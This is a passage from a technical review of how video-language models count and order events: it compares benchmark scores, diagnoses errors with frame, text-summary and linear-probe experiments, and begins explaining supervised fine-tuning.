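Each task has easy, medium and hard versions. In the cup tasks, for example, the easy videos last 10 seconds and have four swaps, while the hard ones last 20 seconds and have eight. In eight of the 25 tasks, the model has to list every step, such as each swap, and not just the final answer. All models received two frames per second and no worked examples, and only exact matches counted as correct.

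The table shows accuracy in percent. Apart from Gemini and GPT-5.4, all the models are open.

| | Overall | Counting, easy | Medium | Hard | Ordering, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.6 | 58.4 | 36.0 | 30.8 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7 | 56.4 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 12.5 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
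| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 11.8 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, thinking | 10.3 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| KimiVL-16B, thinking | 7.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
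| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 6.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, thinking | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| KimiVL-16B | 2.9 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 2.4 | 13.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

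The two commercial models score about the same on easy counting, with Gemini ahead by about five questions out of 250. On hard counting, Gemini gets 30.8 percent right and GPT-5.4 gets 5.6 percent. A test with only short, easy videos would not have shown this difference.

The counting score also combines two skills. Two of the five counting tasks ask for the full sequence of events instead of a number, and Kwan and colleagues also report these separately. The scores on the other three follow by subtraction, if every task has the same number of questions:

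| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, number only | 74.0 | 52.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.4, number only | 52.0 | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full sequence | 35.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, full sequence | 63.0 | 20.0 | 9.0 |

Gemini is far better at counting, while GPT-5.4 is better at listing short sequences. Exact matching may exaggerate the difference in listing, because it marks a correct list as wrong if the format is unexpected.

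Ordering scores hardly fall as the videos get harder. These tasks also test reading, since a model that misreads one letter gets the whole sequence wrong. A model that scores 38 percent may therefore put events in the right order more often than that. State tracking is the hardest group of tasks for both commercial models. Gemini scores 14.0 percent on the easy version and 3.0 percent on the hard one.

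The overall score gives the five groups equal weight, although state tracking has twice as many tasks as some of the others. When every question counts equally, Gemini scores 25.9 percent and GPT-5.4 scores 20.1 percent. People score far higher on either measure, but part of the gap may be because the models saw fewer frames. The videos run at 30 frames per second, and if the three human annotators watched them at normal speed, they saw 15 times as many frames as the models.

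#### Scores near zero

Ten of the 15 open-model results are lower than random guessing would score, assuming each multiple-choice task has four options. Nine of the 25 tasks are multiple choice, so a model that guesses on those and gets everything else wrong should score about 9 percent overall. The best open result, 12.5 percent, is only about three points higher. The ranking of the open models is therefore weak evidence of their ability to follow a video.

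LLaVA-Video-7B apparently answered only one of 3,750 questions correctly. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone should produce about 340 correct answers. Formatting can explain a score so far below chance, but poor perception can't. The scoring program extracts only the text between special markers, so a model that omits them probably gets no credit. On CountVideoBench, which accepts answers in any form, the same model scored close to the best commercial models.

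Models also gave the wrong kind of answer. Asked how many times a ball changed direction, GPT-5.4 answered "C" and Qwen3-VL-8B in thinking mode answered "A". Such mistakes matter to developers building software around a model, but they don't show whether the model can count.

Formatting is a less likely explanation for the low scores on hard counting. Given the same instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 9.6 percent on easy counting and 0.4 percent on hard counting. It could evidently produce a readable number, so the longer and more complex videos are the more likely cause of the drop. Reporting coverage would separate formatting failures from counting errors for every model.

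#### Thinking mode

Thinking mode lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 11.9 to 6.6 percent but raised KimiVL-16B's from 2.9 to 7.6 percent. Kwan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps only if it is based on the right visual evidence.

Thinking lowered the overall score of Qwen3-VL-30B from 11.8 to 10.3 percent but improved its counting and ordering at every level of difficulty. On easy ordering, its score rose from 17.0 to 28.5 percent, the highest result for any open model. The losses came from the other task groups. On hard spatial tasks, most of which are multiple choice, its score fell from 12.5 to 1.5 percent, far below the 19 percent expected from guessing. Even a model that reasons badly should sometimes guess right, so many of its outputs probably contained no usable answer, perhaps because the reasoning reached a length limit.

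### Linked questions about longer videos

*Video-MME-v2* covers a much wider range of skills and uses real footage. It has 800 videos averaging 10.4 minutes, and more than 80 percent of them date from 2025 or later, so models are less likely to have trained on them. Each video has four linked questions with eight options each. The benchmark scores the four answers as a group, using the two rules described earlier, and random guessing earns about 4 out of 100.

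The questions have three levels. Level 1 covers finding and combining information, including counting objects. Level 2 covers change over time, including ordering events and counting repeated actions. Level 3 requires more complex reasoning, for example about a plot or people's intentions.

In the next table, "with sound" means that the model received the audio or a text version of it.

| | Frames | With sound | Frames only |
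|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 90.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1 per second | 43.3 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 per second | 42.5 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 512 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| MiMo-v2-Omni | 1 per second | 38.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 37.0 | 26.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 64 | 36.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 64 | 30.6 | 20.7 |

The best open model, Qwen3.5-397B, outscores GPT-5 when it receives 512 frames, or about one every 1.2 seconds of a typical video. But GPT-5 received only 50 frames, or one every 12 seconds. With 64 frames, Qwen3.5-397B scored 6.4 points lower than GPT-5. The result at 512 frames is useful to someone choosing a model for long videos, but it doesn't show that Qwen3.5-397B would do better than GPT-5 with the same frames.

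The gap also depends on what counts as open. *Video-MME-v2* describes Kimi-K2.5 as open in its introduction but lists it with the commercial models in its results. If Kimi-K2.5 counts as open, the best open model with 64 frames is less than a point behind GPT-5.

Sound accounts for part of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Qwen3.5-397B, which is 10.3 points with sound and 7.9 without it. Gemini received the original audio, which conveys tone of voice and noises, whereas models that can't process audio received text. The scores without sound are the better comparison for visual counting or ordering.

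Gemini 3 Pro scores 64.0 on Level 1, 50.0 on Level 2 and 40.6 on Level 3. *Video-MME-v2* finds this pattern in all the models and interprets it as a sign that mistakes in basic perception carry over into understanding time and then into reasoning. However, scores would also fall if the higher levels had harder questions. Without sound, Gemini does slightly better on Level 2 (45.4) than on Level 1 (43.2), probably because some Level 1 questions are about the audio.

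More frames didn't always help on this test either. Going from 64 to 512 frames raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode from 23.2 to 26.2 but lowered that of Qwen3.5-122B from 26.7 to 25.1. Thinking also had mixed effects. It lowered KimiVL-16B's score by 3.3 points, although it had raised that model's score on Video-MME-Logical. Some of the gain on Video-MME-Logical may have come from the model following the required answer format more often.

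### Model size as an explanation

Commercial models might lead because they are larger. Their makers rarely publish sizes, so outsiders can't test this directly, but they can test it indirectly by comparing models of different sizes within an open family. The table shows scores averaged across the three difficulty levels of Video-MME-Logical, with the smaller model's score first.

| Family | Sizes | Counting | Ordering |
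|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B and 72B | 2.5 → 4.1 | 0.0 → 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B and 30B | 3.3 → 4.0 | 19.3 → 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking | 8B and 30B | 3.2 → 10.8 | 5.2 → 24.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8B and 30B | 4.3 → 4.4 | 15.7 → 2.5 |
| LLaVA-Video | 7B and 72B | 0.0 → 5.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The larger model counts noticeably better in only two of the five pairs, and one of those is LLaVA-Video, where the smaller model gave almost no usable answers. Ordering improves greatly in two pairs and gets much worse in one. Some of these jumps are probably also due to formatting, since guessing on the one multiple-choice ordering task should give an average of about 6 percent. Formatting affects the ordinary Qwen3-VL pair less, and its larger model does about as well as the smaller one.

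Larger models don't consistently do better on other counting tests either. On CountVideoBench, LLaVA-Video-72B did much worse than the 7B version, while Qwen3-VL-32B did somewhat better than the 8B version.

The number in a model's name can also be misleading. Qwen3-VL-30B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, while the 8B version uses all 8 billion. By that measure, the "larger" model is the smaller one. On *Video-MME-v2*, the Qwen3-VL models without thinking rank exactly by the parameters they use per token:

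| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Score with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 25.0 |

The newer Qwen3.5 models follow this pattern only roughly. Qwen3.5-27B, which uses all its parameters, scores 23.9, ahead of Qwen3.5-122B at 20.9 and just behind Qwen3.5-397B at 24.5. So size seems to help with video questions in general, at least when measured by the parameters in use. But the benchmark's total score also covers recognition, sound and world knowledge, and a larger model may improve on those without getting better at counting or ordering.

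### Scores for the newest models

Most of the commercial models in these comparisons had successors by late 2026, but few video scores have been published for them. As of 5 December 2026, Google DeepMind's comparison tables include one video test, LVBench, which covers long videos. Gemini 4 Neon scores 89.0 percent, GPT-6.2 Sol 87.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 83.7. All three are commercial, so these scores don't measure the gap between commercial and open models. A single score for long videos also doesn't show whether the models have become better at counting.

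The table gives no frame budgets for LVBench, so the 1.4-point lead of Google's own model is hard to interpret. Google gave more detail in 2025, when *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* stated that its tests used one frame per second, up to 256 frames, except for a test on hour-long videos, which used 7,200.

Stating the frame rate may soon not be enough, because some Gemini models can choose their own frames in agentic mode. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced this mode on 1 September and reported up to 7 percent better accuracy on standard video benchmarks and up to 88 percent fewer tokens than with a fixed frame rate. Two runs on the same video could use different frames, so testers would need to record what the model loaded. Doshi and Lučić list counting repeated movements as one use, but the reported accuracy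 gain is not a result for counting.

Google DeepMind's tables contain no video scores for Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Argon. Independent testers evaluated Argon on EvOrderBench, where it scored well above the best open model. That 2026 result is the most recent comparison of open and commercial models on selecting, ranking or counting in video.

Neither Google's tables nor the selection, ranking and counting results above include video scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max, though their makers may have published some elsewhere. Public leaderboards don't always add independent evidence. For example, Epoch AI's *Video-MME* page takes its scores for the original 2,700-question benchmark from the official leaderboard, so agreement between the two doesn't confirm a result.

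## Finding where a wrong answer arises

The scores so far show how often models are wrong but rarely why. If a model counts 12 lunges in the clip of 20, some of the lunges may be missing from the frames it received, or the model may have failed to recognise them. It may also have lost track of the total, or had the information to give the right total but written a different number. Each fault needs a different remedy, but all of them can produce the same wrong answer.

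Researchers can infer the cause of a wrong answer from the answer itself. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to label 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models, and Claude attributed 28 percent of the video failures to a missed decisive cue. It based the labels on the question, the right answer and the model's answer, so they can show that a cue was missing from the answer but not whether it was missing from the frames. Researchers test this by changing one stage of the process and checking whether the answer changes.

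| Where the answer fails | What the experiment does |
|---|---|
| The evidence is not in the frames | adds frames or movement data, or removes the key frames |
| The model does not perceive it | replaces the video with text, or enlarges the relevant detail |
| The model does not keep or combine it | asks for more steps of reasoning about the same kind of footage |
| The model holds the answer but does not report it | reads the answer from the model's internal state |

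### Evidence missing from the frames

*Moment-Video* has 1,000 questions about brief events, 472 of them on counting. In a sample of 300 questions, 88 percent of the decisive moments lasted a second or less, so a model that receives one frame per second can easily miss them. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 19.7 percent of the counting questions correctly at one frame per second and 30.1 percent at five. Qwen3.5-27B stayed between 18 and 20 percent at every rate from 1 to 16.

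Two annotators also checked whether the frames contained enough evidence to answer each of the 300 questions. At one frame per second, the frames clearly showed only 42 to 44 percent of the necessary events. At eight frames per second, they showed at least 90 percent, and the annotators judged the evidence sufficient for 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model. The four open models still answered only 21 to 32 percent of those questions correctly, so missing frames explain some errors, but far from all. The annotators could see the correct answers, which makes brief, blurred evidence easier to recognise, so asking people to answer from the same frames would be a stricter check.

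The researchers also removed the frames that showed the decisive events. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the sample's 142 counting questions fell from 28.9 to 13.4 percent. The model could then only guess the count or infer it from the surroundings, but it was still right almost half as often as before, so some of its correct counts with the full set of frames were probably guesses too.

Shuffling the frames lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on all 472 counting questions from 21.4 to 11.0 percent. Its accuracy on whether an event happened rose slightly, from 28.9 to 29.6 percent. Unlike counting inserted needles, counting actions depends on frame order, because a model needs the order to identify where one action ends and the next begins. The drop in counting accuracy shows that Qwen3.6-27B used frame order to some extent. InternVL3.5-30B, which started lower, fell only from 14.2 to 10.8 percent.

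#### Movement between the frames

More frames cost more tokens, but a video file already contains a record of the movement between them. To save space, video compression describes many blocks of a frame by how far they have moved from another frame. Li, Ding and Li (2026), in *Counting Beyond Frames*, use these movements to test every possible count. Their method, CoDiCount, takes the direction of movement θ at each moment and the share s of the clip's total movement completed by then. For a candidate count n, it computes

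φ = θ − 2πns

This subtracts an angle that makes n full turns over the clip. If n = 20 for the lunge clip, the angle makes half a turn while the woman goes down and another half while she comes up. Down and up are also half a turn apart, so after the subtraction both halves of each lunge fall in the same half of the circle. With n = 17, the turns don't stay aligned with the lunges, and the directions spread around the whole circle. CoDiCount gives a higher score to counts that bring the directions closer together. Pauses don't affect this, because s advances only when something moves.

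The method then uses these scores to adjust the answer of a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. This adjustment required no further training and raised the score of Dream-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 23.0 to 57.5 percent on MotionBench's repetition questions and from 31.5 to 43.2 percent on TOMATO's action-counting questions. On the repeated cycles in SVCBench, where no model had scored above 11.1, Dream-VL's score rose from 0.0 to 66.1.

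As a control, Li and colleagues shuffled the movement data in time. Dream-VL's overall score on SVCBench fell from 29.1 to 24.2, almost exactly what it scored without the count evidence. The benefit therefore comes from the order of the movements, not just their amount.

An improvement with CoDiCount doesn't prove that missing frames were the original problem, because CoDiCount does the counting as well as supplying the evidence. The repeated cycles in SVCBench are also more regular than those in real footage, because they come from looped clips. On MotionBench, CoDiCount raised Dream-VL's accuracy from 21.7 to 90.8 percent on gaming videos but only from 24.2 to 30.1 percent on industrial ones.

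### Evidence in the frames that the model does not perceive

*VideoReasonBench* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests perception by replacing the video with text. Each of its 240 videos shows 5 to 14 operations on something partly hidden. In one type, numbered tiles appear on a board, a cover hides the numbers, and the tiles slide around. In another, cups swap places, some with coins under them. The questions ask for the order or number of operations, the hidden arrangement, or what would happen next.

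The table gives the percentage of right answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, with the video and with a text summary, and for people who watched the video.

| Question | Video | Text summary | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 44.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| Number of operations | 41.7 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Hidden arrangement | 27.9 | 84.2 | 80.0 |
| Difference between two moments | 27.1 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
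| Arrangement after further operations | 13.8 | 56.2 | 67.5 |
| Operations needed to reach a goal | 9.6 | 47.9 | 42.5 |
| All | 27.4 | 72.2 | 73.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that perceiving fine detail over time is a major bottleneck. But their text summary does more than correct the model's perception. Because they built it from the true sequence of operations, it also lists the separate moves in order and leaves out everything irrelevant. A model given the summary can read each move instead of working out that a tile seen in two places made one move, and it can count by counting the entries in the list.

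The summary also makes up for any frames the model missed, but this effect is probably smaller, because an operation in the tile and cup videos takes just under three seconds on average and Gemini received one frame per second. A better test of perception would list the visible position of every tile or cup in each sampled frame and leave the model to work out the moves. If accuracy stayed near 27 percent with that list, the difficulty would be in connecting the frames rather than in seeing what each one shows.

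Another test enlarges the evidence instead of describing it. *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 questions about small or brief details in 138 videos, averaging 11 minutes. The researchers marked the relevant times for most questions and, where it made sense, drew boxes around the relevant objects. Gemini 3 Pro answered 17.0 percent of questions correctly with the whole video, 21.6 percent with only the relevant segments, and 41.2 percent when the picture was also cropped to the relevant area. The researchers controlled the total number of visual tokens, so cropping gave the model more detail in that area.

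Giving Gemini the whole video with the relevant times and boxes written out as text helped much less than giving it the crops, and it scored 23.6 percent. Gemini may be poor at using written coordinates, but the difference suggests that many details were too small for it to make out even when it was given their location. The boxes cover only 6.8 percent of the frame on average. Small details don't explain all the errors, since Gemini still got 59 percent of the questions wrong with the crops.

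### Evidence that the model does not keep or combine

Some errors also remain when models answer from text summaries, which remove the need for perception. With the summary, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's overall score rose only from 7.2 to 22.3 percent. It named the order of operations correctly 62.5 percent of the time but worked out the hidden arrangement only 7.5 percent of the time, even though the summary included every move. Better vision alone would do little to help this model with the harder questions.

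Liu and colleagues also varied when the video reveals the hidden arrangement. If it appears at the start, a model can update it after each move. If it appears at the end, the model has to retain the moves and may have to work backwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.9 percent when the arrangement came first and 45.1 percent when it came last, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 35.3 to 19.6 percent. The moves are no harder to see when the arrangement comes last, so most of this drop probably comes from difficulty retaining and combining them.

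Thinking mode provides more evidence because it adds reasoning without adding frames. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the order of operations from 22.5 to 44.6 percent. The researchers class this as a test of perception, but the frames were the same in both modes, so many of the errors without thinking must have arisen after the visual information reached the language model. Thinking helped less on the number of operations, raising accuracy from 34.2 to 41.7 percent. These questions also ask for details of each operation, such as the tile's position before it moved, so a correct total alone scores nothing.

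### A count that the model holds but does not report

The codec experiment gives a first sign that reporting the answer can fail on its own. CoDiCount normally lets several tokens of the answer change together, which matters for a number such as 71. When Li and colleagues let it change only one token at a time, Dream-VL's score on repeated cycles fell from 66.1 to 16.7. The movement evidence for the count was the same, but the answer reflected less of it.

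Khoshnoodi and Bargal built RepProbe to study this stage in ordinary models. It has 42,233 clips, each with 1 to 20 complete repetitions. They cut 32,233 of the clips from 1,038 exercise videos in RepCount, an older collection whose annotators had marked where each repetition starts and ends. One video can supply clips of 3, 8 and 15 push-ups from its start, middle and end, so the count can vary while the person, the room and most other things stay the same. The other 10,000 clips are simple animations, such as a flashing disc or a swinging pendulum. All of them last four seconds, so their length gives no clue to the count.

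The table shows off-by-one accuracy on the exercise clips, in percent.

| Model | 1–6 repetitions | 7–13 | 14–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCounts (specialist) | 87.5 | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| RepNet (specialist) | 79.1 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 62.1 | 43.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.0 | 23.0 | 7.3 |

None of the seven general models exceeds 22.2 percent on the highest counts, while ESCounts, a network trained only to count repetitions, reaches 65.6 percent. Specialist networks don't always do better, however. The older RepNet scores slightly lower on these counts than Cosmos, one of the general models. Cosmos had an advantage over the other general models because it received four frames per second, or 57 frames for a typical clip, while they received 16 frames per clip.

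Too few frames can't explain all the errors on high counts. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a fixed number of frames per repetition. With eight frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL's mean absolute error still rose from 2.9 on clips with 5 repetitions to 7.9 on clips with 20, and Cosmos's rose from 2.5 to 4.6. With only one frame per repetition, both models were off by about 14 on average on clips with 20 repetitions.

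However, the errors at eight frames per repetition became smaller relative to the count. Qwen3-VL was off by 59 percent at 5 repetitions and 39 percent at 20, and Cosmos by 49 and 23 percent. The clips with 20 repetitions also required 160 frames instead of 40, so the longer input could have caused part of the increase in absolute error. With dense sampling, these two models are inaccurate throughout the range, not only at high counts.

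#### Reading the count with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Khoshnoodi and Bargal applied it in four steps:

1. They gave the model a clip and asked for the number of repetitions. Just before it wrote its answer, they recorded the activations after its last layer, a long list of numbers h.
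2. They did this for 1,000 clips with known counts.
3. They trained a classifier with a set of weights w and a constant b for each count from 1 to 20. Its prediction is the count k with the highest score, w_k · h + b_k.
4. They applied the classifier to clips from other source videos and compared its predictions with the model's own answers.

The model's last step, the language head, turns activations into words. It has almost the same form as the probe, since it also computes a weighted sum of h for every token it could output. If the probe can read the count from h, the language head could too, given suitable weights.

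The next table shows mean absolute error on a set of exercise clips in which each count appears equally often. The last row shows the error from always answering "10", which can be calculated from the counts alone.

| | 1–6 repetitions | 7–13 | 14–20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, answer | 2.45 | 6.97 | 13.43 | 7.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, probe | 2.27 | 3.23 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, answer | 1.91 | 3.20 | 6.35 | 3.91 |
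| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, probe | 1.62 | 2.99 | 2.75 | 2.49 |
| *Always "10"* | 6.50 | 1.71 | 7.00 | 5.00 |

The probe does much better than the models' answers on high counts, but only slightly better on low ones. Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that the models represent the count and mostly fail when converting it into an answer. The models' answers cluster on a few numbers, as they did in *CountVideoBench*, and tend to be number words that are common in text.

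The probe had an advantage over the models because it learned from 1,000 examples that the counts range evenly from 1 to 20, which the models were not told. With that knowledge alone, always answering "10" gives an error of 5.00, lower than Qwen3-VL's 7.88. The fairest estimate of what the activations add is therefore the drop in error from 5.00 to the probe's 3.05, which is still substantial. Telling the models the range in the prompt would show how much of the gap remains.

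Reporting is only part of the problem. On these clips, Cosmos's answers were within one of the true count about 38 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the probe's predictions and about 72 percent for those of ESCounts. Even if Cosmos reported everything the linear probe can read, it would still be well behind ESCounts, the specialist model.

#### What the probe might be reading

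A probe can succeed by reading something that merely goes along with the count. Khoshnoodi and Bargal checked several possibilities:

- A probe trained on shuffled labels had an error of 6.57, no better than random guessing, so the method doesn't produce good scores by itself.
- Duration is a clue to the count, but a predictor that used only duration had an average relative error of 57 percent, compared with 30 percent for the probe on Cosmos.
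- A probe for whether a clip came from the start, middle or end of its video was right 38.7 percent of the time, close to the 33.3 percent expected by chance.

The animations remove duration and scenery as clues. On these, the probes' mean error was about 0.6, compared with 7.8 for the models' answers. The models' answers look almost constant. Always answering "3" would produce errors of 1.5, 7 and 14 in the three ranges, close to Qwen3-VL's errors of 1.50, 6.99 and 13.91.

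But it is hard to conclude from the probes' low error that the model counted the repetitions. At the standard setting, a model receives 16 frames of each animation, enough for at most 8 repetitions at two frames per repetition. Yet the probes did about as well with 14 to 20 repetitions as with 1 to 6. The model can't have counted 20 flashes in 16 stills simply by adding them up. Because the animations are perfectly regular and equally long, each number of repetitions may produce a recognisable pattern in the stills, which a probe can learn to match with a label. If so, the activations identify the number of repetitions even though the model hasn't counted them.

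A probe on the first of Cosmos's 36 layers had an error of 2.91 on the exercise clips, compared with 2.49 on the last layer. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore available before the language model has done much processing. It could be a rough estimate of speed and length rather than a running total. For Qwen3-VL, the error fell further, from 4.09 to 3.05.

#### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

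Information that can be read from a model's activations may play no part in its answer. For example, the activations may also reveal the colour of the exercise mat, but changing the colour wouldn't normally change the count. Khoshnoodi and Bargal acknowledge this and don't treat probe accuracy as evidence that a model can count. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers must change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

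El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied wrong counts in still images of one to nine objects. They trained one probe to read the true count from the activations and another to read the count the model was about to give. Both probes worked well on most of the models but often relied on different directions in the activations. Pushing the activations from the direction for the model's answer towards the direction for the true count raised accuracy on all four sets of images, while pushing them in random directions lowered it.

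The experiment therefore shows that the direction the probe found can influence the answer. It doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction, because the researchers had to know the true count to choose which way to push. Another of their results has more practical value. They trained a probe to predict when the model was wrong and asked the question again only in those cases, which improved accuracy by up to 15.6 points without using the right answer to the question being asked.

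These methods require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on commercial models. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses similar methods on open Qwen models and states that it does not assume closed models with the same errors fail for the same reason.

#### The case against the image encoder

*CountVideoBench* attributes the error to a much earlier stage, the vision encoder. Most encoders learned from images paired with captions, which rarely depend on an exact number, so the encoders' output may contain little information about quantity. The argument goes back to tests of CLIP, which matches images with text. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) found that CLIP often failed to retrieve images with the number of objects stated in a caption, and *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) also concluded that CLIP models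 don't understand quantity well.

These tests compare a summary of the whole image with a summary of the text. Multimodal models instead receive separate information about each patch, which can preserve where the objects are even if the summary loses how many there are. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with pictures of Go boards. They trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text. Its accuracy dropped to zero on pictures with 50 or more stones, although it had learned the necessary numbers from text. A probe could still identify from the encoder's output which points held a black stone, and adding up its results gave the right total even for 120 stones.

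The probe only had to detect single stones, and the researchers added them up. Their result shows that the encoder represented the stones separately, but it doesn't show that the encoder represented their number. However, Pang and colleagues found that the model could often judge whether a picture and a text contained equal numbers of items. For most pictures with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model evidently represented some information about quantities that it couldn't give as numbers.

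They also showed that the model used the information about individual stones. When they masked the activations for one to five stones, the answer fell by exactly the number masked. They did this only with up to 49 stones, where the model counted correctly, so it is less certain what happens when the model miscounts.

Go boards are easy for an encoder because the stones never overlap and each one exactly fills a patch. In a crowded street, the encoder may well lose objects. The Go board evidence therefore shows that a model can miscount even when its encoder has kept every object separate, but it doesn't rule out encoder errors in other scenes. For repetitions in video, the encoder explanation is also incomplete because no single frame shows the count. An encoder that processes frames separately can at best describe each pose accurately and leave the counting to later stages. Preferred numbers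 don't show where the error arises, because a model could fall back on them whether it lacks the count or has it but fails to report it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can have the same faults and still answer correctly. VideoZeroBench therefore also tests whether models can identify when the supporting evidence appears and where it is in the picture. The time a model gives counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the annotators' time, and a similar rule applies to the boxes it gives for location. The table shows the percentage of all 500 questions that each model got right under three standards. The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions.

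| | Answer | Answer and time | Answer, time and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67.6 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

The drop is partly a result of the scoring. Only 442 questions have annotated times and only 320 have both times and boxes, and questions without the required annotations automatically fail the stricter standards. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 124 questions correctly. If these were spread evenly, about 110 had annotated times, and Gemini found the right time for 71 of them, or roughly two thirds. About 79 had both times and boxes, and it met the full standard on 9, which suggests that it often finds the right time but rarely marks the right place.

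Marking the place is also a separate skill. The overlap between the model's box and the annotators' box must exceed 30 percent of the area they cover together. A box of the right size that is off by half its width and half its height overlaps by only 14 percent, and the objects are often small. Seed 2.0 Pro drew the most accurate boxes but answered only 10.6 percent of the questions correctly.

Meng and colleagues also ask for the answer, the time and the boxes in separate prompts. A model could base its answer on the right object and then fail to draw a box around it, so a bad box doesn't prove that the answer was a guess. In *Moment-Video*, three models were 13 to 16 points more accurate on questions where they located all the decisive events, but those questions may have been easier.

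Removing the evidence tests more directly whether an answer depends on it. Gemini 3 Pro answered 17.0 percent of the questions in VideoZeroBench correctly with the video and 6.8 percent with neither picture nor sound. Up to two in five of its correct answers with the video may therefore not have needed the video.

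## What fine-tuning changes and how to tell what was learned

If a model counts or orders events badly, the natural remedy is to train it on more examples. Several research groups have done this with open models, and scores rose every time on the kind of question used in training. But scores can also rise because a model learns the expected answer format, the most common answers or a shortcut in the training clips. To find out what a model learned, researchers need tests that differ from the training questions, and control runs that repeat the training without the information the ability depends on.

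### How supervised fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a clip, a question and the right answer. A training program computes how probable the model finds the right answer y, given the clip and question x, and turns this into a loss:

loss = −log p(y | x)

The loss is 1.39 if the model gives the right letter a probability of 25 percent, and 0.11 if it gives it 90 percent. The program changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this for hundreds or thousands of batches of examples. The loss depends only on the answer, not on how the model reached it. If training clips with 20 lunges are always longer than clips with 10, judging by length lowers the loss just as counting does.

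The program can change all the parameters or use low-rank adapters, which need much less memory. An adapter leaves a matrix W of the model's parameters as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + s · BA

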